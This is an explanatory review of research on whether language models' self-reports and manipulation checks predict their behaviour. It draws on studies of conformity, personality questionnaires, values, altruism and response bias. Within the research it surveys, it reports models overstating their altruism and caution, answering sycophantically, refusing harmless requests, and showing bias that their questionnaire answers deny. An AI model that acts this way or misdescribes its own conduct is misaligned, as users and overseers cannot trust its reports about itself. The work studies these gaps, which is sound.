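# Validity of self-report and manipulation checks in experiments on language-model agents

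## What are self-reports and manipulation checks meant to show?

Researchers now routinely run psychology experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model takes the participant's place. It receives instructions, makes choices, sometimes exchanges messages with other models, and fills in questionnaires. A language-model agent is a language model with a role, a task and usually some memory or other agents to interact with, and its outputs count as its actions.

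Many of these studies use self-reports and manipulation checks. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own attitudes, traits, intentions or states. A manipulation check measures whether an experimental treatment changed the variable it was meant to change, and is often itself a self-report. Psychologists developed both for use with people, and have argued for about ninety years over how far to trust people's answers. It is much less clear what a language model's answers are evidence of.

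### An invented experiment

A researcher asks an agent, "Which city lies further north, Rome or New York?" The agent answers Rome, which is correct. The researcher then shows it answers from five other participants, all of whom chose New York. Both the participants and their answers are invented. The researcher asks the question again and records the second answer. The agent then rates the statement "I was influenced by the group" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The control condition is the same, except that the five participants answer an unrelated question about their favourite season.

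The treatment is the five wrong answers. The behaviour is the agent's second answer, which shows conformity if it moves from Rome to New York. The self-report is the rating from 1 to 7, which the researcher also uses as the manipulation check. If the wrong answers put the agent under influence from the group, agents who saw them should give higher ratings than agents in the control condition. Here the researcher assumes that the rating tracks whatever influence the group really had. A question such as "How many of the other participants chose New York?" would require less trust in the agent's report, because it has a right answer, but it would only establish that the agent had registered the treatment.

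Suppose the researcher runs each condition 100 times. When the wrong answers are in view, 40 agents switch to New York, compared with 4 in the control condition. The average rating is 2.1 with the wrong answers in view and 1.9 in the control condition. This is a dissociation, because the treatment changed the behaviour but barely changed the self-report. The manipulation could have failed and the switching could have some other cause, or the manipulation could equally well have worked and the rating could be a poor measure of it.

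Real experiments come close to this design. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions that pair two words. The model answers first on its own, then again after seeing invented answers in which every other participant picks the word it chose less often when alone. Social pressure could explain why people in Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments gave the group's wrong answer, but the paper holds that such pressure has no meaningful analogue in a language model. If that is right, a manipulation check that asks agents to rate felt pressure has nothing to measure, however many of them switch answers.

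### How an agent differs from a human participant

Apart from what training has stored in its weights, an agent can use only what is in its context window, the text that the model can process at one time. When the agent in the example gives its rating, the window still holds its first answer, the five peer answers and its second answer. The agent can work out that it switched by comparing its two answers, as anyone with the transcript could, whereas a person in the same position relies on memory.

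The researcher can control this record more closely than in any human study. A session is one continuous conversation, and a new session starts with none of the earlier text. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reruns published human studies on models. It can ask an agent a question and then keep both the question and the answer out of the agent's memory. The agent still has access to everything that came before the question, but the question cannot affect what comes after. The placement of a questionnaire matters a good deal. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the link between self-report and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) disappeared when the two were measured in separate sessions.

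Chance also works differently in language models. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield Rome on one run and New York on the next. For this reason, *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), a study of moral choices by simulated chief executives, ran each of its two prompt conditions five times for every executive.

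Running a model 100 times averages out noise, but it is not equivalent to testing 100 participants. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) explains the difference in terms of the sampling unit, the unit over which a result generalises. In a human study, the unit is the participant, and each participant is drawn from a population. A model with fixed weights has no such population, so the researcher has to vary the stimuli instead. In the running example, 100 runs of the Rome question give a good estimate of how one model handles that question. A claim about the model's conformity in general needs many questions, and a claim about language models in general also needs many models.

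It can also be unclear who is answering. A persona prompt assigns the model a character, trait or demographic profile, such as a 54-year-old nurse who dislikes conflict. A high rating from this agent might describe what happened in the session, or it might be what the model writes when playing such a nurse. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists deciding which identity or identities a model embodies as a first challenge for anyone who uses models as experimental subjects.

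The problem remains without a persona because post-training, the training that turns a base model from a predictor of text into an assistant, also gives the model a default way of describing itself. An agent might rate its susceptibility at 2 because post-training favoured descriptions of a careful, independent assistant, regardless of what the agent does when five peers disagree with it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) allows for this possibility by presenting its 100-item questionnaire as a probe of "alignment-shaped self-description" and advising against using it to predict behaviour.

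### Reliability and validity

Four terms from psychological measurement help to say what could be wrong with the rating of 2.1.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure when nothing relevant has changed. A rating is reliable if the same agent gives about the same number when it repeats the same session. This is easy to achieve, since an agent that answers 4 to every question is perfectly reliable.

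Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts something else. In this example, it is how well higher ratings predict switching. The example tests this only weakly, because the agent gives its rating after the switch and can look back at what it did. Asking for the rating beforehand, in a separate session, would be a stricter test.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. If influence ratings went together with switching only because agents compared their two answers and reported a difference, the ratings would measure a visible change of answer, and an agent that had switched by chance would also report influence. Personality questionnaires raise a more basic doubt. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gives two possible explanations for a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its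 scores on the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits: the self-reports may be uninformative, or human trait words may not describe how models differ from one another.

Internal validity is a property of the whole experiment. An experiment is internally valid if the treatment, and nothing else that differed between the conditions, produced the difference in outcome. In the example, the words "New York" appear five more times in the treatment text than in the control text. If repetition alone makes a model more likely to produce those words, then some of the 36 additional switches are due to repetition rather than to the presence of a group.

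### What psychologists found about people

These worries predate research on machines. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same establishments asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

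LaPiere's study, published in 1934, became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but it is weaker evidence of this than its fame suggests. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) reports a later objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had stood at the desk. A similar objection applies to agent research whenever one session supplies the self-report and another supplies the behaviour. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that readers also misunderstood what LaPiere was criticising. On this account, LaPiere regarded an attitude as a tendency to act and saw a gap between that tendency and the questionnaire that claimed to measure it, a problem now called poor construct validity.

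By the late 1960s psychologists had published at least 45 studies that compared stated attitudes with observed behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above .30 and often near zero. A correlation of .30 means that differences in attitude account for 9% of the differences in behaviour. Wicker doubted that people have stable underlying attitudes that guide both their words and their actions.

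The reply that most changed the field's practice was Ajzen and Fishbein's *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977). Any action has a target, a context and a time, and a question about attitudes can specify these or leave them open. Ajzen and Fishbein found strong relations only where the attitude measure and the behaviour matched closely, at least in target and action. Much of the earlier research had used a broad attitude, such as a view of the church, to predict one narrow act, such as a donation. Ajzen and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of eight studies that varied this match and held everything else constant. Attitudes towards the specific behaviour correlated .54 with it, and general attitudes only .13.

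A researcher can match the self-report to the behaviour in two ways. One is to narrow the question, so that the agent in the example rates "I would keep my answer to a geography question if five others gave a different one" rather than "I am an independent thinker". The other is to keep the broad question and add up many acts, because one changed answer to one question about Rome is a poor test of whether an agent's general description of itself is true. In one study of religious attitudes, general attitudes predicted single acts poorly but correlated between .61 and .71 with a total over 100 religious behaviours.

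A better match does not help with items about causes, such as "I was influenced by the group." Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, they pick a cause that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

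The closest human parallel to the running example is a set of experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, which showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. The subjects persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. People who had only heard the experiments described also wrongly predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

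Because subjects and outsiders agree in this way, Nisbett and Wilson count a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, subjects read a job application in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Subjects judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. For judgements of intelligence, their reports correlated .94 with the real effects, but the guesses of outsiders who never saw the application correlated .98. For judgements of liking, the subjects' correlation was −.31, and outsiders did no better.

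Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that their reports of causes tend to be right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. Critics challenged the statistics in several of the studies, including the job application study, and thought it more useful to ask when people have access to their own mental processes. These criticisms do not undermine the observer test, which is easy to run on agents. The researcher gives a second model the transcript and asks it how much the group influenced the first. If the second model's ratings are as accurate as the agent's own, the agent's ratings add nothing to what the transcript already contained.

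### Learning about models and learning about people

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes two aims in this research. Some researchers want a cheap and accessible replacement for human respondents, while others want to understand the machine itself, much as researchers study animal cognition to understand animals. These aims require different evidence. According to Liu and colleagues, a claim about people requires a demonstrated correspondence between agents and humans, whereas for a claim about AI, a departure from the human pattern is as informative as a match.

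That correspondence is hard to establish in general. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a comparison covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An effect in agents is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of the same effect in humans. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that small wording changes that greatly altered an item's meaning made human and model answers diverge, even for a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. They advise checking models against human responses for every new application.

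More recent work makes narrower claims. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests whether a treatment effect keeps its sign when agents replace the human group. It treats a match as support only for that task and setting, and a reversal as a case where researchers should go back to human participants. Hullman and colleagues prefer to collect some human data in every study and use the differences between human and simulated answers to correct the estimate statistically.

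The same rating can be accurate as a forecast of what people would say and inaccurate as a report on the model, or the reverse. People who conform in this experiment may deny that the group affected them, as Latané and Darley's bystanders did. If so, and if the 40 agents that switched to New York rate the group's influence at about 2, their ratings forecast people's answers well but are wrong about the agents, since the group's answers did change the agents' answers (assuming that the experiment has internal validity). If the agents rate the influence at 6 instead, the ratings are much too high as a forecast of what people would say. They look accurate as reports on the model, though the observer test would still be needed to show whether they rest on anything beyond the transcript.

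## Do a model's answers about itself predict what it does?

On most questionnaires researchers have tried, a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour weakly or not at all. Some of the studies behind this conclusion test whether models that score higher on a trait also show more of it. Others test whether models claim more of a trait than they show, or whether a prompt that changes the claims also changes the behaviour. These tests can give different results. If every model overstated its altruism by the same amount, each self-report would be wrong, but ranking the models by self-report would still put them in the right order.

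### Human personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models two questionnaires made for people, one on the Big Five traits and one on self-regulation. Six models were small (versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with at most 8 billion parameters) and six were large (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o).

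The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, a card game had them choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried a penalty. To test for stereotyping, they matched names associated with different social groups to good or bad words. They also answered factual questions and stated their confidence twice, which gave one score for how accurate their confidence was and another for how consistent it was. For sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma alone and then again after a user had taken the opposite view. Each model did everything 27 times, under varying system prompts and degrees of randomness.

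Human research suggests which direction the association should take for most pairs of trait and task. For example, extraverted people take more risks. In the models, about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction expected from humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The 52% figure means that a trait score gives no guide to whether a model will behave as a person with that score would, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use models in place of people. The 24% figure is a little more encouraging for researchers studying the models themselves. Chance alone should make about 5% of associations significant, so some scores probably do carry information about behaviour, but a researcher cannot tell in advance which ones or in which direction. Much of the analysis also compares runs of one model with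 each other, and Han and colleagues found that post-training makes a model's questionnaire answers much more uniform from run to run. This low variation limits how strongly the scores can correlate with behaviour.

Qwen3 235B was the exception, with 82% of its associations running in the human direction and a confidence interval that excluded 50%. One exception among 12 models could be luck. However, GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) also scored above the small Llama and Qwen models (43 to 50%), so the match may improve with scale.

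Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits directly. They used a persona prompt to make the models agreeable, repeated the questionnaire and the sycophancy task, and tested how well each score predicted whether the persona was present. Self-reported agreeableness predicted it strongly, with a regression coefficient (beta) of 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher meant about 50 times the odds that the persona was present. Sycophancy was not a significant predictor, with a coefficient of 0.03, or 1.03 times the odds.

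The result held up fairly well across three ways of writing the persona. The agreeableness coefficient stayed between about 3.6 and 4.4, while the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and reached significance once. Similarly, a persona high in self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the regression on self-reports included all six traits and the regression on behaviour included only one score, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. It is still safer to say that the personas had little effect on behaviour than that they had none, and the lay summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the ICML conference describes a "much weaker effect". A researcher who had used the agreeableness questionnaire as a manipulation check would have concluded that the persona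 worked, although it barely changed sycophancy, the behaviour of interest.

### Questionnaires written for models

One objection to these results is that human trait words may not suit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, tests it. Contreras wrote 300 items about model behaviors that human inventories leave out, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Models rate their agreement with 240 of the items on a five-point scale. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

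Contreras put every item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each and always in a fresh session. The models were available in early 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Factor analysis, a method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together, then sorted 100 of the agreement items into five traits:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
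- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: original, confident and opinionated answers
- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

This questionnaire is good by the usual internal standards. Each half of the runs produced the same five traits, and the models' scores hardly changed between the halves.

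To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each of the 25 models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. One request asks for restaurant recommendations, which invites an opinionated answer without requiring one. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits. Across models, the average correlation between self-report and these ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Four of the five correlations remained near zero after correction for unreliability in the measures.

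The failure of self-reports to predict human ratings is most informative for guardedness. The raters were most consistent about this trait, so the models clearly differed in how cautious their replies were, yet self-reported guardedness correlated at −.14 with the ratings. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

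The correlation for verbosity was higher, at .40. Self-reported verbosity did not predict the length of replies (the correlation with word count was only .12), but it did somewhat better at predicting unrequested offers of further help (.35). Contreras concludes that it tracks how much unsolicited elaboration people perceive. This makes some sense, because an added offer or disclaimer is easy to observe and carries little moral weight, and people also describe themselves most accurately on traits of this kind. However, guardedness was easy to observe too. Contreras suggests that post-training rewards caution more than brevity, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are. The verbosity result is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70 and the trait depended more than any other on a single developer's models.

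The objection about human trait words is therefore not enough to defend self-report, at least not in this form. However, Contreras had written agreement items and situation items about the same tendencies, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −.07), even though both are self-reports. Some of the gap between questionnaire and behaviour may therefore come from a difference that would appear between any two formats, even two self-report formats.

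### When models judge the behaviour

Human raters are expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. Contreras used both human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the 2,500 replies, except those from its own developer's models. Their ratings correlated .51 on average with the human ratings, which would normally count as support for using models as judges.

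Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. If Contreras had used only model judges, the responsiveness scale would have appeared to predict behaviour well.

The correlation with the judges stayed high (.67) and the correlation with people stayed low (.30) when Contreras controlled for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these surface features do not seem to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the judges and the models under test share a similar concept of a good assistant. The responsiveness items come from 11 of the 12 topics that Contreras wrote questions about, and together they describe something like general helpfulness. A model whose post-training pushed it strongly towards that concept might describe itself accordingly, and also write replies that other models rate as helpful and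 people do not. Nobody has tested this. The evidence for the difference is one uncorrected significance test (p = .04), and with 25 models Contreras could not rule out that all three measures reflect a single trait plus noise.

Judges also have simpler biases. Their verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for the human raters. Bias is less of a risk when a judge only has to identify which of two actions a reply recommends, because it doesn't have to rate the reply's quality.

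### Advice and altruism

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used a model judge for this simpler job. The Google-led team reworded statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as policies for giving advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the other side when upset became a recommendation that people should do so. They turned 155 statements into 2,262 dilemmas, each with one action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Each of the 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had to recommend one action in at most two sentences.

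All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison uses only dilemmas that divided the human annotators, because an obviously right answer could mask a model's own tendency. The models that rated themselves higher on a trait were also often not the ones whose advice showed more of it. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice that matched it, and for several traits it went with less.

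The poor ranking is better evidence than the mismatch on impulsiveness, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. That proportion depends on how attractive the writers made each option. The paper concludes that self-reports "poorly predict actual LLM behavior". Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) were more cautious in a summary for Google Research under the same title, where they wrote of "potential limitations" in direct self-reporting.

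The problem of scale is more serious in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), which compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with 17 choices, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it. The average self-rating was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5% and compares with the 65.6% of choices that favoured others. By this measure, 18 of the 24 models overstated their altruism. Grok 4 Fast scored 89% on the questionnaire and 56% on the choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% and 85%. But a self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 is not a prediction that the model will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time, and a different set of 17 choices could have removed or doubled the gap.

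The correlation avoids this difficulty. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic chose somewhat more altruistically (r = .36), although the confidence interval runs from −.04 to .66. Andric notes that 24 models are too few to reliably detect correlations below about .50. A correlation of .36 would be higher than most in Wicker's review of human research. So this study is not good evidence that models' altruism ratings are uninformative.

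Both studies forced the models to choose. When Andric offered a balanced middle option in a pilot, every model took it every time. In both studies the model was also advising someone else, so it gave up nothing itself, and its choice may be closer to a statement than to an action. Models can behave quite differently when a choice means giving something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in arbitrarily named groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. With GPT-4.1 mini, showing the group names added 6.2 points of favouritism when the agent could keep no points for itself, but only 1.8 when it could keep some.

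Chen's experiments, which include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also showed that a group member's success or disgrace changed what agents said but not how they treated the rest of the group. Agents even changed how much they would pay to say it, by displaying the group's badge or disowning the member.

### Stated values

In studies of values, the size of the gap between what a model says and what it does can depend heavily on the scoring. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. The models then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Shen and colleagues report "alignment rates" from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o mini, and call the misalignment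 substantial.

Yet the chosen action contradicted the stated value in only 14 to 19% of cases. The alignment rate is low because it is an F1 score, which here measures how well the two sets of answers match on "disagree". Models agreed with most of the values, so disagreements were rare and a moderate number of mismatches lowered the score sharply. The raw percentages, however, can make stated values look more predictive than they are. If a model agreed with 80% of the values in both tasks, its answers would match 68% of the time even if the two sets were unrelated. GPT-4o mini's answers matched about 85% of the time, which suggests that its stated values did help predict its choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo looks worse because in almost all of its mismatches it had disagreed with a value and then picked the action that expressed it.

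The response options can matter just as much. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) derived two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models, one from direct comparisons between pairs of values and one from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings correlated at about .2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the direct comparisons, the correlation rose to about .7, because weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. But when the dilemmas offered these options too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because they declined to choose so often that few choices were left to rank. A forced choice can therefore record a preference that the model does not have, and part of the gap between report and behaviour is then noise.

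Choosing between two written actions is close to filling in a questionnaire. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested behaviour closer to ordinary use. They gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised on moral dilemmas. None of the questionnaires predicted the matching behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations.

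The questionnaires related to one another as theory predicts, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have seen nothing wrong. But many answers changed when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, which is a sign of response bias. One plausible reason for the negative correlations is that post-training teaches models to reject openly sexist statements, which are easy to recognise, but has little effect on which adjectives they choose in a reference letter.

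Reasoning before acting may not make models' behavior match their self-reports more closely. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares stated values with the dialogue that models write in 4,941 scenarios, and finds that the mismatch persists when the models reason explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so the question remains open for their tasks.

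### Agents that play other people

Researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people may care less about what a model says about itself than what it says about the people it plays. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B) how characteristics such as age, education or openness affect trust. The same models then played 50 personas in the trust game. Each persona received $10 and decided how much to send to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it, so sending more indicates more trust.

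For each characteristic, Mannekote and colleagues compared the order the model had predicted with the order in its simulated transfers. The median rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, ranged from 0 to .83 depending on the model and the wording of the question. All three models predicted the order correctly for openness. For education, the correlation was negative in every case. These figures are rough because some characteristics have very few levels. US citizenship has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

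Explaining the rules of the game before asking the models for their beliefs did not help. When asked to predict dollar amounts, the models exaggerated greatly. They overestimated, by more than 50 percentage points, the share of the variation in transfers that openness explained.

Mannekote and colleagues also put the model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. In one comparison, this raised the correlation between those beliefs and the model's behaviour from .50 to .80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from .40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from .40 to about zero for Gemma. Mahajan and colleagues similarly gave each model its own ranking of the 16 values, which rarely helped and made the Claude models less consistent. Models followed beliefs supplied by the researchers less closely. When Mannekote and colleagues altered the original beliefs only slightly, Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour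 correlated with the altered version at .30. So a researcher who tells a model that older people are more generous cannot assume that its older personas will send more money.

Predictions about a single persona had a similar weakness. The models predicted their own transfers over six rounds against a partner whose strategy they knew, and for most combinations of model and partner, the errors grew with the number of rounds. These results don't show whether the beliefs or the transfers were closer to those of real people, because the study had no human participants.

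### Twenty-five models are a small sample

The studies differ in what they treat as one observation, and this affects what their correlations mean.

| Study | Models | What the comparison runs across | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 12 | Mainly runs of one model | Card game, word matching, stated confidence, moral dilemmas |
| Contreras | 25 | Models | Rated replies to 20 requests |
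| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 | Models, and statements within a model | Advice in dilemmas |
| Andric | 24 | Models | Choices between two options |
| Jung and colleagues | 17 | Models | Letters, housing recommendations, advice |
| Shen and colleagues | 7 | Values and settings within a model | Choices between two written actions |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 24 | Values within a model | Choices in dilemmas |
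| Mannekote and colleagues | 3 | Groups of personas within a model | Money sent |

Studies that compare models have tiny samples by the standards of personality research. Contreras estimates that about 50 models would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. The effective sample is even smaller than the number of models, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Contreras's average of .09 has a fairly narrow interval and is evidence against a moderate relationship overall, but the results for single traits, and Andric's result for altruism, are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

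An experimenter usually has one model and two conditions, and needs to know whether that model's answers change when its behaviour does. A correlation across models doesn't measure this. It shows whether a questionnaire can pick out the more cautious of two models, which is useful to a buyer choosing between them. Self-reports could fail to rank models correctly and still track changes within each one, for example if each model's ratings were too low by a different fixed amount but still rose and fell with its behaviour.

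The evidence from within individual models is more mixed than the evidence from comparisons across models. Han and colleagues' persona experiment counts clearly against self-report, as does Taubenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model's agreement with a statement predicts little about its advice. Shen and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues report more favourable results, at least when the questions and the choices concern the same values and the scoring does not count indifference as inconsistency. Broad human inventories did worst. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that questionnaires about the specific behaviour, given in the same session, predicted it far better than the Big Five did.

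## What besides an attitude shapes a model's questionnaire answers?

A model that answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 may agree with the statement, or it may tend to pick 4 whatever the statement says. Psychologists call such a tendency response bias. It could account for some of the weak correlations between self-report and behaviour, because a preference for high numbers may be unrelated to how a model treats its users. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated response bias from the traits that questionnaires are meant to measure, and found that bias accounts for most of the differences between models.

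### Separating trait from bias

In a questionnaire on neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item, because agreement indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less of it. A neurotic respondent agrees with the statement about worry and disagrees with the one about keeping cool, while a respondent who likes high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues put this into an equation:

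response = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale.
- k is the direction of the item, +1 if it is forward-keyed and −1 if it is reverse-keyed.
- b is the respondent's response bias. A positive b pushes every answer up and a negative b pushes every answer down.
- The error is anything else that affects the answer to that item, and it averages out to zero over many items.

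The average answer to forward-keyed items (k = +1) is θ + b, because the midpoint m cancels. For reverse-keyed items (k = −1), the average is 2m − θ + b, or 6 − θ + b on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher bias b therefore raises both averages, but a higher trait level θ raises the forward-keyed average and lowers the reverse-keyed one.

Suppose model A has a neutral trait level of 3 and a bias of +1, while model B has a trait level of 4 and no bias.

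| | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) | Average on forward-keyed items | Average on reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | +1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 − 4 + 0 = 2 |

A researcher who used only forward-keyed items would conclude that the two models were equally neurotic. The reverse-keyed items separate them, and the two averages are enough to recover both unknowns:

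θ = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

b = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − m

For model A, the trait is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 and the bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. For model B, the trait is 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and the bias is (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0.

The same idea gives a test for a group of respondents, which is to correlate their forward and reverse averages. The correlation is −1 if respondents differ only in the trait, since those with higher forward averages have lower reverse averages, and +1 if they differ only in bias, since both averages rise together.

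When respondents differ in both, the sign depends on which varies more. The covariance of θ + b with 2m − θ + b has a negative contribution from the trait, which enters the two averages with opposite signs, and a positive contribution from the bias, which enters both with the same sign. The constant 2m drops out and the cross terms cancel, which leaves:

covariance = variance of b − variance of θ

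The correlation is therefore negative when traits vary more than biases and positive in the reverse case. If trait and bias are also independent, as Meyer and colleagues assume, and there are enough items for the error to average out, the variance of each average is the sum of the trait and bias variances. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation r. The share of variation due to bias is (1 + r)/2, so trait and bias contribute equally when r is zero.

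### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 post-trained models a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five, in which 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Forty-six models were open-weight (anyone can download them), with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered every item in a fresh session. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used existing answers from 20,993 people.

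| | Correlation between forward and reverse averages, across the five traits | Share of variation due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −.69 to −.82 | 9 to 16% |
| Models | +.61 to +.81 | 81 to 90% |

Five of the models, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer, gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations range from +.55 to +.74, so the share due to bias is still 78 to 87%. The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain a "not", so trouble with negation does not explain the result either.

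The percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one answer that is bias. If post-training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to those differences, even if each model reported it accurately. This does not seem to have happened, because the estimated traits mostly lay near the midpoint of the scale.

More capable models are less biased, but size alone makes little difference. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25 across traits and was never significant. The proprietary models were less biased, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

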